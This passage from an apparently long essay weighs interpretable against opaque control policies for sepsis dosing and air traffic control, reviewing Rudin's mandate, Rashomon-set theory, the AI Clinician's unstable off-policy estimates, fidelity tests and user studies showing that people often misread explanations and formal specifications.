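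Rudin argues that any explanation of a black box must be wrong in some cases, since a perfectly matching explanation would make the black box unnecessary, and that the user can't tell which cases those are. A surrogate that agrees with the original 90% of the time gives a wrong account in one case out of ten. Even a surrogate with the right outputs may rely on different inputs. ProPublica journalists fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them, and concluded that COMPAS was racially biased. Rudin considers it entirely possible that COMPAS depends on race only through its correlation with age and criminal history.

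Two of her practical objections matter to anyone supervising a dosing policy. The first is that users often have information that the model lacks. The COMPAS score, for example, leaves out the seriousness of the current charge, and judges may not realise that they have to add it themselves. Similarly, a doctor who knows of a heart problem missing from the record cannot tell from an opaque model's dose how far to adjust it. The second is that longer forms are more likely to contain data-entry errors. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries contain at least one error, compared with 3% of forms with three.

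Her proposed mandate would put the burden on the seller. Selling a black box when an equally accurate interpretable model exists might count as false advertising. Since a published model earns no licence fees, she suggests paying developers a lump sum. She concedes that the rule could drive companies away if lawmakers applied it too broadly. Her weaker version would require a company that introduces a black box to also report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

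Rudin says she has not yet found a high-stakes problem that needs a black box, though she allows that one could exist. Almost all her applications predict a single outcome. A policy that acts every hour and changes its own later inputs is a harder case, and her examples don't show whether it needs a black box.

### Many equally good models

The best general argument that interpretability reduces performance only slightly comes from what the statistician Leo Breiman called the Rashomon effect. For many datasets, many quite different models perform about equally well. The Rashomon set consists of all the models in a class that perform nearly as well as the best one. If the set is large, it probably includes some simple models.

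*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with data on loan defaults from FICO, an American credit-scoring company. FICO supplied the data for a competition in explaining black boxes, whose organisers thought that no interpretable model would be accurate enough. An eight-layer neural network classified 72.2% of the test cases correctly, and boosted trees, which combine many small trees, classified 72.3% correctly. An interpretable model that adds up a few sub-scores reached 73.8%, and a single decision tree with seven leaves reached about 72%. The cross-validated figures have error margins of roughly two points, so none of these differences means much.

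The argument that large Rashomon sets contain simple models is geometric. It assumes that every complex model has a simple one within a distance δ, where distance measures how differently two models behave. Any ball of radius δ centred on a complex model then contains a simple model. If 40 such balls fit inside the Rashomon set without overlapping, the set contains at least 40 simple models that perform almost as well as the best. The conclusion depends on the assumption that a simple model is always nearby. Shallow trees can closely approximate many deeper trees, but not necessarily every network.

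Noise helps to explain why the sets are often large. When chance strongly influences the outcome, a complex model tends to fit chance patterns in its training data, so a careful analyst simplifies it anyway. A larger share of the simpler models then perform close to the best. Rudin and colleagues therefore expect little or no trade-off in predicting loan defaults, criminal recidivism or many medical outcomes. They expect a small set when a complicated function determines the outcome without noise.

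If the same reasoning carries over to control, it favours simple policies for sepsis, where survival is very noisy. It gives much less reason to expect a simple policy to suffice in an air traffic simulator, where the positions and headings of the aircraft largely determine what happens next. This inference is tentative because the theory concerns predictions from a fixed dataset.

Models with equal accuracy can still give different predictions for the same person. On the FICO data, scrambling one variable, an external estimate of risk, raised the boosted trees' loss by 18% and the additive model's by 1%. Two dosing policies with the same expected return could likewise recommend different doses for the same patient, and the reasons given for each dose could differ even if both explanations were faithful to their policies.

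The argument also does not help someone who has already chosen a network and wants a simple account of it. Real outcomes are noisy, so many models fit them equally well, but a trained network is a fixed function without noise. Rudin and colleagues acknowledge that the trade-off returns in this case. A hospital may therefore find a seven-leaf tree that predicts outcomes as well as its network does, but no tree of that size that reproduces the network's answers.

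### Why a restriction can hurt, help or do nothing

Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, avoid having to define interpretability. They assume only that someone has marked some of the available classifiers as interpretable, and ask what happens when a learning algorithm has to choose among those. The error of the classifier it learns has two parts:

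error = approximation error + estimation error

The approximation error is the error of the best classifier in the class. The estimation error is the extra error from choosing a worse classifier because data is limited. Restricting the class can never lower the approximation error, but it often lowers the estimation error, since an algorithm with fewer options is less likely to fit chance patterns. Total error falls only if the estimation error drops by more than the approximation error rises.

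In an invented example, the best opaque classifier has an error of 4% and the best interpretable one 6%. With 1,000 training cases, estimation error adds 5 points to the first and 1 point to the second. If estimation error falls with the square root of the amount of data, 100,000 cases would reduce these additions to 0.5 and 0.1 points.

| Training cases | Opaque classifier | Interpretable classifier |
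|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4% + 5% = 9% | 6% + 1% = 7% |
| 100,000 | 4% + 0.5% = 4.5% | 6% + 0.1% = 6.1% |

The restriction improves performance with the small dataset, reduces it with the large one, and makes no difference at some size in between. Papers that find a trade-off and papers that find none can therefore both be right.

Restricting a policy to an interpretable form can also make learning slower. Dziugaite and colleagues give the example of a rule made of three alternatives, each a list of conditions joined by "and", which a person can read easily. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can always find a good rule of this form, even when a perfect one exists. An efficient algorithm can learn an equivalent rule if it is allowed to use a much longer list of conditions, which is harder to read. A manufacturer's failure to find a good interpretable policy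 is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

The analysis covers yes-or-no classifiers trained on independent cases, and the cases a control policy encounters are not independent. The distinction between the two kinds of error still seems useful. A company with a good traffic simulator can generate more data, so estimation error should shrink and restricting the policy is less likely to help. Sepsis researchers, however, have a fixed number of patient records. Sun and Tang's estimate effectively rested on 48 patients, and with so little data a simple policy might well do better than a complex one because it has less room to fit noise.

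### A case with no cost: mazes

Mansour, Moshkovitz and Rudin (2022), in *There is no Accuracy-Interpretability Tradeoff in Reinforcement Learning for Mazes*, prove that a decision tree can be an optimal policy for one family of control problems. In these problems, an agent must reach a goal in as few steps as possible through a d-dimensional space containing k box-shaped obstacles aligned with the axes. Each action always moves the agent one step along one axis unless an obstacle blocks it. Every such maze has an optimal policy in the form of a tree whose depth grows no faster than a constant multiple of log k + 2^d. Each node of the tree may test a linear function of the agent's position.

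The proof is easiest to follow in two dimensions:

1. Extend every side of every obstacle into a line across the whole plane, and add a horizontal and a vertical line through the goal. The lines form a grid of rectangles, and each rectangle is either entirely free or entirely blocked.
2. Some shortest route always runs from the agent's starting point to a corner of its rectangle and then from corner to corner. There are at most about 4k² corners, so a standard algorithm can calculate the best route from each of them in advance.
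3. The tree finds the agent's rectangle by binary search, halving the list of possible lines with each test. This takes O(log k) tests.
4. It then compares the total distance to the goal by way of each of the four corners, and chooses the shortest.

With 100 obstacles there are up to 201 lines in each direction. The agent needs at most 19 tests: 8 to find its column, 8 to find its row, and 3 to compare the corners. A person could follow those 19 tests for one decision, but the complete tree distinguishes up to about 40,000 rectangles. Mansour and colleagues measure complexity by depth, which suits an operator checking one action, but a regulator who wants to read the whole policy would care more about its size.

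The term 2^d comes from the number of corners of a d-dimensional box, which is 4 in two dimensions and 8 in three. It is manageable for an aircraft's position, but for a patient described by 38 features it is about 275 billion, which makes the guarantee worthless. The bound is lower if most of the starting coordinates are zero. Mansour and colleagues suggest that a maze can in a sense represent drug dosing, with the maximum safe dose as an obstacle. But the theorem requires that moves either succeed predictably or each fail with the same fixed probability, leaving the agent where it was. It does not cover a patient whose blood pressure falls while the dose goes up.

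The authors do not claim that interpretable models can match opaque ones in every domain. They point out that for Go, chess and protein folding, researchers know of excellent opaque systems but no interpretable equivalent, and nobody knows whether one exists.

### A limit on simple explanations

*The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) proves a result that seems to point the other way: an explanation that is sufficiently less complex than the model it explains must give a different output for at least one input. The complexity of a function here is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that computes it. If the explanation and the model agreed on every input, they would be the same function, and the shortest program for the explanation would also compute the model. The model would then be no more complex than the explanation, which contradicts the assumption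 that the explanation is less complex.

A regulator can therefore write a rule that no explanation can satisfy. For any model and any permitted error, an explanation needs some minimum complexity, and a rule might require that error while capping complexity below the minimum. In the staircase example, a tree of equal columns needs 50 leaves to keep disagreement to 1%, so it cannot also meet a limit of 10 leaves.

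The theorem guarantees only that the explanation is wrong on at least one input, and for a dosing policy that input could be a combination of readings that no patient will ever have. A large network is also not necessarily complex in Rao's sense. A network with a million weights may have learned only to act when x > y, a rule that fits in one line of code. Kolmogorov complexity cannot be calculated in general, so an inspector could not use it to test a product. An explanation that only has to be right for patients similar to the one being treated can be simpler than one that has to be right for every patient, and Rao treats such local explanations separately.

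Article 13 of the EU's AI Act sets no maximum complexity or error for explanations. This is hard to reconcile with Rao's suggestion that the article may demand the impossible by asking for interpretable output from complex and accurate systems. Rao's result would apply to a stricter law that required short, near-perfect explanations of any model on the market. A manufacturer could comply with such a law by selling a policy simple enough to serve as its own explanation and accepting any resulting loss of return.

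### Benchmarks on trained policies

Much of the early work on readable policies copied them from networks. VIPER, which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama introduced in 2018, first trains a network and then fits a decision tree to its choices. It applies the remedy of Ross and colleagues, with the network as the expert. Because some disagreements with the network lose more return than others, VIPER gives more weight to situations in which a wrong action would lose more. On small tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, the tree performed as well as the network. Mansour and colleagues observe that most methods for building interpretable policies are heuristics, so a good result on one task doesn't guarantee a good result on another.

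In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Assisting Air Traffic Controllers*, Mehmeti, Gigante and Venticinque (2025) treat the trade-off as an established fact. They write that sophisticated policies perform better, while simpler models may miss critical aspects of the work, but they do not compare their own policy with a simpler one. They train a network on a very simple task, in which one aircraft crosses a square 40 nautical miles wide from top to bottom and has to avoid a circular no-fly zone with a radius of 5 miles in the middle. At each step, the aircraft can turn 5 degrees left, turn 5 degrees right or fly straight on. The network has two hidden layers of 128 units and a total of 17,795 parameters. In the sample flight they present, the aircraft avoids the zone and reaches the target.

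A two-part rule should do about as well. The aircraft heads for a point 6 miles to one side of the zone's centre and, once level with it, heads for the exit. Apart from the first few turns to get on course, that route is 40.8 miles long and stays about 0.7 miles outside the zone. The shortest legal route is 40.3 miles. Both routes bring the aircraft steadily closer to the exit, so under the study's scoring both should earn close to the maximum of 200 points. In this task, the 17,795 numbers therefore add almost no performance over an interpretable rule.

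Real traffic is much harder to control than one aircraft. Twenty aircraft form 190 pairs that could come into conflict, and a turn that resolves one conflict may create another. An interpretable policy could perform much worse than an opaque one in such traffic, but an experiment with one aircraft cannot measure the difference.

Researchers can compare treatment policies only if they can tell how good each one is. The AI Clinician shows how difficult that can be.

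### How good was the AI Clinician?

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues trained the AI Clinician in 2018 on the records of 17,083 intensive care patients with sepsis. For each of its 750 states, they counted how often each dose led to each of the other states or to survival or death. They used these counts to calculate which of 25 combinations of fluids and vasopressors had the highest expected return in each state. The policy is a table with 750 rows, but it is still hard to read because each row stands for a cluster of similar measurements that a computer formed without regard to clinical meaning.

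The AI Clinician's developers claimed that off-policy evaluation gave its policy a higher estimated return than the doctors' actual treatment. They also claimed that, in a second, independent set of records, mortality was lowest among patients whose doctors had happened to give the doses it recommended.

The second finding is weak evidence that the recommended doses save lives. Patients who deteriorate unexpectedly often receive unusual doses, so a difference between the doctor's dose and the recommended one may be a sign of severe illness rather than a cause of death.

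Jeter and colleagues made a more specific criticism in 2019. *How Consistent Are Clinicians?* (Park, Sivaraman and Perer, 2024) summarises it as a concern that the method may learn to recommend dangerous treatment for the sickest patients. Many of these patients die whatever their doctors do, so the usual doses get consistently low values. Doctors seldom use the other doses, so their estimated values are noisy and sometimes high by chance. An algorithm that picks the dose with the highest value will tend to pick a rarely used one.

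A hypothetical example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose that half of the patients in some state survive regardless of the dose, and that ten rare doses were each given to five patients. The chance that at least four of the five survive is 19% for any one dose, and 87% for at least one of the ten. The algorithm would then estimate a survival rate of 80% or more for that dose, compared with 50% for the usual treatment, although the dose makes no difference. Later researchers have tried to prevent this by excluding rare actions or lowering their estimated values, but this can also rule out unusual treatments that work.

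The off-policy estimate has also proved fragile. In *Delphi*, a 2026 conference paper, Tao, Qin and colleagues rebuilt the AI Clinician and scored it with several estimators on 4,189 recorded courses of treatment. Weighted importance sampling is the usual method, described earlier. The truncated version caps the weights so that a few patients cannot dominate the result. The bootstrapped versions average the result over 100 random resamples of the patients. The doubly robust estimator adds a separate model of the expected return and is reliable if either the weights or the model is correct. Higher scores are better.

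| Estimator | AI Clinician, 750 states | AI Clinician, 100 states | Delphi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted importance sampling | 0.944 | 0.914 | 1.470 |
| Truncated | −0.844 | 0.823 | 1.280 |
| Bootstrapped | −0.346 | 0.866 | 0.782 |
| Bootstrapped and truncated | −0.222 | 0.779 | 0.715 |
| Doubly robust | 0.123 | −0.041 | 1.290 |

With 750 states, the AI Clinician looks good by the first estimator and bad by the second. These two estimators differ only in the cap on the weights, which suggests that a few heavily weighted patients produced the good score. Reducing the number of states to 100 makes the policy look much better by three of the five estimators and slightly worse by the other two.

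Tao and colleagues propose Delphi, a system that comes closer to an interpretable policy. It combines a neural network with if-then rules, some taken from medical guidelines and some extracted from an earlier network. One rule might recommend a medium dose of vasopressor if blood pressure is low and lactate is high. If a patient meets these conditions to degrees of 0.9 and 0.7, the rule applies with a strength of 0.63. Delphi multiplies this by the confidence it has learned for the rule, say 0.8, to get a support of about 0.5. Because another component then weighs the rules against the network's action values, a doctor can read the rules but cannot work out the final dose from them alone.

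The authors conclude that Delphi generally performs better than earlier systems, but their figures are more mixed. Among the seven policies they compare, Delphi ranks first on three estimators, fourth on the bootstrapped one and fifth on the bootstrapped and truncated one. Removing the rules lowers its score on four of the five estimators and raises it slightly on the other. This is at most a hint that readable rules can help when data are scarce. The comparison does not measure how much performance is lost by making a policy interpretable, because a doctor could not follow any of the seven from beginning to end.

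### When the records cannot settle the question

Better estimators may not solve the problem, because the records may contain too little information about what different doses do. Park and colleagues tested this on about two million hours of records from 33,779 patients. They trained models to predict how a patient's severity scores would change over the next 6, 12 or 18 hours. Some models received the doses that doctors gave during that time, and others received only an average dose. Both sets of models predicted about equally well, though the actual doses should have improved predictions if their effects were visible in the data. Replacing the true doses with randomly shuffled ones, or with zeros, changed the prediction error by at most 0.1 standard deviations.

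Doctors did not all treat similar patients the same way. In a second test, the researchers could predict doses only poorly from the patients' condition, particularly for fluids. Yet the outcomes showed little relation to these differences in dose. The researchers caution that their models may not have made good use of the doses, and that the scores may depend more on unrecorded factors.

The finding has two possible explanations. Moderate differences in dose may matter little, in which case many policies, including some very simple ones, would be about equally good, and choosing an interpretable one would sacrifice almost no performance. Or doses may matter but the records are too noisy to show it, and a simple policy could lead to avoidable deaths without anyone noticing. Researchers cannot tell from data of this kind which explanation is correct.

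This makes Rudin's mandate hard to apply to sepsis dosing, because the mandate requires someone to judge whether an interpretable policy performs as well as an opaque one. Small differences matter, as the earlier example of missed errors showed, but Sun and Tang's interval for the survival rate under their policy was 4.4 points wide. The outcome would therefore depend on who has the burden of proof. Rudin intends the seller to show that no interpretable policy is as good, and this uncertainty would then keep the opaque policy off the market. The opaque policy would stay on the market if a regulator instead had to show that an equally good interpretable policy exists.

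Her weaker proposal would be easier to adapt. A manufacturer could report the estimated returns of its product and of the best interpretable policy it managed to train, using several estimators and stating the uncertainty of each. A hospital could then see whether the product's claimed advantage was larger than the error in measuring it.

A randomised trial would settle the matter more directly, but with mortality at about 40%, it would need roughly 75,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of one percentage point between two dosing policies.

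## Tests of whether explanations are faithful and understood

An explanation is much easier to test than a dosing policy. A tester can check whether a blood pressure reading really influenced a recommendation by changing the reading and running the software again, without knowing the right dose or waiting to see whether the patient survives. Researchers can also measure whether people understand an explanation by giving volunteers a quiz. Many results from both kinds of test are discouraging.

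### Testing an explanation by changing the input

Take the earlier patient with low blood pressure, for whom a feature-importance method ranked blood pressure first, lactate second and age last. A fidelity test could go like this:

1. Record the recommended dose and the policy's action values for this patient.
2. Replace the blood pressure with a reading from another patient, say 72 instead of 58, and leave everything else alone.
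3. Run the policy again, and note whether the dose changes and how far the action values move.
4. Restore the original reading, then do the same with age and with an input picked at random.
5. Repeat this for several thousand patients and compare the average changes.

Suppose replacing the top-ranked input changes the dose for 45% of patients, while replacing a random input changes it for 12%. The ranking then contains information about the policy. If the figures were 14% and 12%, a random order would be almost as good.

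*A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a common variant that measures performance instead. Researchers remove the features or moments that the explanation marks as critical and measure how much worse the agent then performs. A larger drop means the explanation is more faithful. They can also remove the parts marked as unimportant, which should make little difference.

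This variant works in a game or a traffic simulator, but in sepsis, off-policy estimates are usually too imprecise to detect such a drop. The variant can also penalize explanations that correctly identify the cause of an error. If a misleading laboratory value causes the policy to recommend too much fluid, an explanation that correctly ranks that value first would get a low score, because removing the value would improve the treatment. Counting changed doses avoids this problem.

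The choice of replacement value can determine the result. No living patient has a blood pressure of zero, so a network's response to that value is weak evidence of how it treats real patients. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast scans, notes that fixed replacement values can distort the results and that researchers have developed methods using more realistic ones. The results also depend on how much of the input the tester changes at once.

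To test an explanation of a dosing policy, a tester has to change related readings together, over a realistic stretch of time. Sun and Tang's network receives the patient's history, so if the tester changes only the latest blood pressure, the network still has the earlier low readings. Inputs also overlap, so if the tester replaces the systolic pressure but not the mean pressure, the dose may stay the same even though blood pressure was the reason for it.

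Image classifiers have gone through more of these tests than control policies. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* recounts two well-known results. Adebayo and colleagues showed that some explanation methods can be insensitive to the model's parameters, so their output may reveal little about what the model learned. Hooker and colleagues removed the pixels each method ranked highest, retrained the classifier, and found that several methods did about as well as a random ranking.

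### Saliency maps of game-playing agents

When a policy takes images as input, feature importance is usually shown as a saliency map, which highlights the areas that most influenced the action. Researchers often use these maps to explain how agents play Atari games. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) reviewed 90 papers and found 46 claims about agents that were based on saliency maps. Only three of these claims had support from any further experiment.

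They then tested three hypotheses of their own, using versions of the games in which they could move objects. Moving a wall or an enemy produces an ordinary game situation, whereas most saliency methods blur or mask pixels, creating images the game would never show.

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. A good tactic is to open a tunnel through the wall so that the ball gets behind it. The saliency map highlighted the tunnel, which fitted a popular belief that agents learn to aim at tunnels. If the agent were doing this, the highlight should follow the tunnel wherever it goes. But the highlight faded when the researchers shifted the wall to the left and grew stronger when they shifted it to the right. Mirroring the whole scene, including the ball and paddle, did not preserve the highlight either, so it depended on the tunnel's position on the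 screen.

Amidar is a game in which the player covers a board while avoiding enemies. The saliency maps often highlighted the displayed score as strongly as the player's figure. The researchers reset the displayed score to zero every few steps, replaced it with random numbers, froze it, or made it count down from 3,000. These changes affected the agent's reward to different degrees, often because the agent died early, yet the maps hardly changed. The correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency was at most 0.27. The maps correctly showed that the score influenced the agent, which is useful to know because the score doesn't indicate where the enemies are, but they couldn't be used to predict which changes would ruin the agent's play.

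The third hypothesis was that enemies near the player were more salient, as they seemed to be when the researchers watched the game. Over 1,000 frames, one of the five enemies showed a modest correlation between distance and saliency (−0.28). When the researchers moved that enemy themselves, the correlation was −0.03.

These results are stronger evidence against people's interpretations of the maps than against the maps themselves. The tunnel's pixels may well have influenced the action in that one frame, but people were wrong to conclude from this that the agent aims at tunnels. A doctor makes a similar leap if they see lactate near the top of a ranking and conclude that the policy is treating poor circulation. To check that conclusion, a tester would need patients who all have poor circulation but differ in other ways.

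Atrey and colleagues tested one type of agent in two games, so their results don't show how often interpretations of saliency maps are wrong. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still describes saliency maps for these agents as mainly exploratory, with little systematic measurement. It mentions a 2021 study in which agents' maps became more like human gaze patterns as their play improved. That is encouraging, but a map can resemble a person's gaze without matching what the network computes.

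### Copies, summaries and written reasons

A surrogate is easier to test than a saliency map because it produces its own actions. The tester runs the surrogate and the original policy on the same cases and counts how often they agree. Half of the works on surrogates that Saulières lists use decision trees. Rao's theorem implies that a tree much simpler than the original policy must disagree with it in some cases, so it matters which cases those are.

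Suppose an opaque policy makes 10,000 recommendations, of which 200 are wrong. A surrogate that reproduces all 9,800 correct recommendations and half of the wrong ones agrees with the policy 99% of the time, yet misrepresents it in 100 of the 200 errors. This pattern is plausible because policies often err in rare situations, and mismatches in a few cases barely affect how well a small tree fits the full set.

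When the surrogate and the policy recommend different doses, showing both on the screen gives the doctor a useful warning. If the screen shows only the surrogate's reasons, the doctor reads a sensible justification for a dose that the policy chose on other grounds. Manufacturers who report fidelity should therefore report it separately for unusual patients and for recommendations that experts consider dangerous.

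Researchers can sometimes prove that a summary is faithful, but the proof may cover less than a reader expects. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2026) summarise teams of robots that each follow their own policy and see only their own surroundings. Their algorithm draws a diagram of the tasks, the robots that completed each one, and the order the tasks had to follow. They prove that the diagram never omits a robot's tasks or puts them in the wrong order.

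The proof applies to a single run. In a search-and-rescue simulation with nine robots and seven tasks, 100 runs produced 100 different diagrams, so a reader who saw three of them would have seen 3% of the recorded behaviour. Boggess and colleagues note that the 100 diagrams had only six different arrow counts, but diagrams with the same number of arrows can still show events in different orders.

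The same work includes an explanation that marks uncertainty but is too long to use. The method can answer questions such as "When do these robots do this task?" by listing the conditions that must hold and those that may need to hold. For a simulated warehouse with four robots and 19 tasks, the answer listed 153 conditions, all of them in the "may" category. An older method, adapted for comparison, gave 267 conditions and presented them all as certain.

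Boggess and colleagues write their explanations with fixed templates, and suggest that language models could make them clearer. A language model might also write its own rationale for a recommended dose. That rationale can be easy to read but false, because the model can produce a medically sensible reason that had no part in the calculation. This can happen even when the same model chose the dose, because writing the rationale is a separate step. A tester can check the rationale in the same way as a feature ranking. If it cites raised lactate, the tester lowers the lactate and checks whether the dose changes. If the dose stays the same, lactate was not decisive, though it may still have been a real reason, since other readings might have been enough on their own. The tester should also vary inputs that the rationale leaves out, such as age or the hospital's name.

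### Can people tell what a policy is trying to achieve?

Anyone who approves a policy before use needs to know its goal. A dosing policy rewarded for keeping blood pressure in a target range may look much like one rewarded for patient survival until the two goals conflict.

In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) tested whether explanations reveal an agent's goal. They trained four agents to play Ms. Pac-Man. One earned points for eating dots, another for eating energy pills and ghosts, and a third for staying alive. The fourth lost points for every moment it survived, so it learned to die quickly. The researchers recruited 100 people online in North America and Britain. Each participant saw a game situation with an explanation of the agent's behaviour and chose one of the four goals, so guessing would be right 25%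 of the time. Participants each answered four questions for each of four explanation methods, giving 400 answers per method.

| What participants saw | Correct | Confident answers | Correct when confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% | 68% | 57% |
| Text and chart of the rewards the agent expects | 34.9% | 45% | 37% |
| Description of the agent's next action | 28.7% | 55% | 28% |
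| Saliency map | 22.5% | 47% | 24% |

The last two columns combine "confident" and "very confident" answers. People who saw a saliency map were confident almost half the time, but their confident answers were no better than guesses. Answers based on a description of the next action were right least often when participants were very confident (21%). Participants' ratings of how well they understood an explanation did not predict their accuracy either.

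Participants who saw the chart of expected rewards scored above chance mainly because of one goal. Only the agent that was trying to lose its lives had negative expected rewards, so participants could recognise it from the minus signs, and about half did. For the other three goals, accuracy was close to chance. With saliency maps, the most common answer was wrong for every goal. For the agent that was trying to lose its lives, the most common answer, given 37 times out of 100, was that its goal was to eat dots. Participants seem to have imagined what a human player would want with the highlighted areas.

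Videos worked best, but they are also closest to simply watching the agent play. Towers and colleagues had no comparison group that watched randomly chosen clips, so it isn't clear that choosing similar situations helped. Some participants also said the instructions or explanations confused them. Even so, people also performed poorly while feeling confident in two earlier studies that Towers and colleagues discuss, which used different questions about agents with different rewards.

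### Reading a summary and learning a policy

Boggess and colleagues had more success, on an easier task. They recruited participants for two studies through university mailing lists. In the first, 20 people with an average age of 22.6 answered questions about teams of robots in a grid world (a simulated space divided into squares), such as which robots could complete a task or whether one task always had to come before another. Each person used both the new summary and an older format with a separate flowchart for each robot. On average, they answered 4.25 of 6 questions correctly with the summary and 3.1 with the flowcharts.

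The second study had 21 participants and tested written answers to "when", "why not" and "what" questions. People predicted the robots' behaviour much better with the new explanations than with the older ones, for all three kinds of question. The differences were unusually large, between 2.2 and 3.0 standard deviations.

Part of that advantage arose because the new explanations included tasks that might happen and the older ones left them out, so people with the older ones lacked information that the questions required. This is a good reason to prefer the new explanations, but it doesn't show that people understood them more deeply. The summary study measured whether people could find facts in a summary, not whether they could notice a problem with the robots' plan. Even with the better summary and a bonus for correct answers, about 29% of answers were wrong.

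Participants' opinions were again a poor guide to which summary helped them more. In the first study, they rated the new summary higher only on completeness, even though they had just learned that they scored better with it.

Another approach is to teach people the policy. In the thesis *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, Narayan (2025) borrowed a classroom method in which pupils correct someone else's mistakes. Participants learned how a robot taxi on a 12-square grid weighs extra steps against driving through mud, and how another robot decides whether to fetch a skateboard. They watched demonstrations and then practised. One group predicted the robot's route, a second also explained each prediction in writing, and a third saw a wrong route, explained the error and corrected it.

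Of the 39 people who took the first test, 30 returned for another about a day later. The groups did not differ significantly on either test, or in how much their scores changed between the two. The thesis still claims that the new methods improve retention, because the average scores of the second and third groups rose slightly while those of the first fell. With about ten people per group, a difference would have to be about 1.3 standard deviations, which is very large for a teaching method, for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The result therefore neither supports the claim nor rules it out.

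The difficulty of the policy had a clearer effect than the teaching method. On the first test, people predicted the taxi's behavior much better than that of the skateboard robot, which faced closer trade-offs. Dosing decisions in sepsis also involve close trade-offs, and they depend on many more than two or three considerations.

### Judging whether a rule is safe

People may misjudge an explanation even when it is perfectly faithful and written in plain English. The best evidence comes from research on formal specifications, which are precise logical rules about what a system must always, never or eventually do. Engineers can build a robot that only makes plans satisfying its specification. Many researchers describe such rules as interpretable. In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) found 25 papers that did so, none of which had tested the claim on people other than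 their own authors.

The test involved 62 adults, some from a volunteer pool at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and some from research groups that specialise in formal methods. It used a game of capture the flag on a grid, in which a blue robot had to fetch a flag and bring it home without running into red robots, which never moved. Each participant judged whether each of 30 specifications guaranteed a win, was impossible to satisfy, or allowed plans that could lose. The specifications appeared as logical formulas, indented English text or decision trees.

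Participants averaged 45% correct, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Random guessing among the three answers would score about 33%. But half of the specifications were valid, so someone who approved every one without reading it would have scored about 50%.

Participants erred toward approving rules. They were right more often than wrong about valid rules, but wrong more often than right, and by a larger margin, about rules that allowed the robot to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that participants may have looked for one winning plan and stopped once they found it. To judge a rule safe, they needed to be sure that no permitted plan could lose. A person has to think of a losing plan to reject a rule, while a computer can search all the plans in such a small game.

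Participants preferred the English text, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy, so the symbols are unlikely to have caused the poor results. An earlier study that Siu and colleagues cite is consistent with this. Students on a specification course interpreted 89% of the symbols correctly, but only 63% of the incomplete operations.

People were hardly more confident when they were right than when they were wrong. The 13 participants who knew formal methods well were highly confident in both cases, although participants with greater familiarity scored somewhat higher. A follow-up, *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), tested active learning, a standard teaching method, on the same kind of task. Its title suggests that this did not solve the problem.

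### Finding faults by watching an agent

A person can also look for faults in a policy by watching clips of its behaviour, without reading any rules. The HIGHLIGHTS summaries mentioned earlier show preselected clips, while *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) lets viewers choose what to look for. In its driving simulation, a user can pick a starting lane, a final lane and a condition, such as staying behind another car, and the system finds matching clips. In the game Frogger, one agent sometimes hopped backwards for no obvious reason, and a user could ask for clips of it doing so even though the road ahead was clear.

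To test this, the researchers gave people with some knowledge of AI a debugging task. Those who could search for clips did better than those who watched a fixed summary, and the researchers saw them form guesses about the agent and then confirm or reject those guesses. *ASQ-IT* (2023), an earlier version of the work, describes a study of this kind with 13 university participants. The car drove normally until a triggering event, such as being in the second lane with another car above it on the screen, and then its behavior changed. Participants had to pick the trigger from four options.

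In one task, the researchers told participants that the car was trying to crash and asked only what triggered this behavior. This tests whether people can diagnose a problem they already know about, but an operator first has to notice that something is wrong. The sample is also small, so if 8 out of 13 people chose correctly, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 32% to 86%.

Other studies also give participants part of the answer. In *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2021), people who were not AI experts watched two agents play Space Invaders, with and without counterfactual explanations, and had to identify the flawed one. They knew that exactly one was flawed, so the task does not measure how often they would have judged a sound agent to be flawed. In *Interactive Explanations* (2021), users received a list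 of three bugs in a program that played Super Mario and took 25 minutes on average to repair them. Only one user failed to fix one of the bugs. People can apparently correct a policy quite well once they are told what is wrong with it.

A structured procedure may help people find faults. *How Far Are We?* (2023), a study of students using ChatGPT for software engineering, used After-Action Review for AI, a method adapted from the debriefings that the US Army holds after exercises. It cites an earlier experiment in which the method helped ordinary users find significantly more faults, and a larger share of the faults they reported were real. If this result holds in other settings, the method would be more useful than one that only makes people more suspicious.

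### From grid worlds to certified operators

Most participants in these studies were students, online workers or other volunteers who had known the system for less than an hour. None of the studies tested licensed air traffic controllers, intensive care doctors or the engineers who certify aircraft systems. The participants' scores therefore can't be used to estimate how often professionals catch errors.

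They can still refute a general claim that anyone can read a certain kind of explanation, since such an explanation should work for a volunteer with a small grid and robots that stand still. Siu's results show that formal rules do not meet that standard, even in English. A company that wants to rely on such rules for a much larger system should therefore have to show that its own users can check them.

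Professionals might do better. A controller knows what normal traffic looks like and may use the same tool for years, whereas Narayan's participants had to learn what the coloured squares meant. But some conditions would be harder. Half of the specifications in Siu's experiment were faulty. If only 2% of a policy's recommendations are wrong, someone who approves everything is right 98% of the time and gets little practice at spotting errors, which could strengthen the tendency to approve. Expertise in the notation may not help much, judging by the 13 confident specialists, though that is a small group.

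The studies of whole policies are more relevant to a regulator's reviewer than to an operator at work, who seldom has time to search for clips and test suspicions. A realistic experiment would give certification engineers several policies, some with planted faults, and count both the faults they find and the sound policies they reject. A manufacturer that only asked the engineers how clear the explanation was would learn very little, since in Towers' study such ratings were unrelated to whether people were right.

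## Laboratory experiments with lay participants

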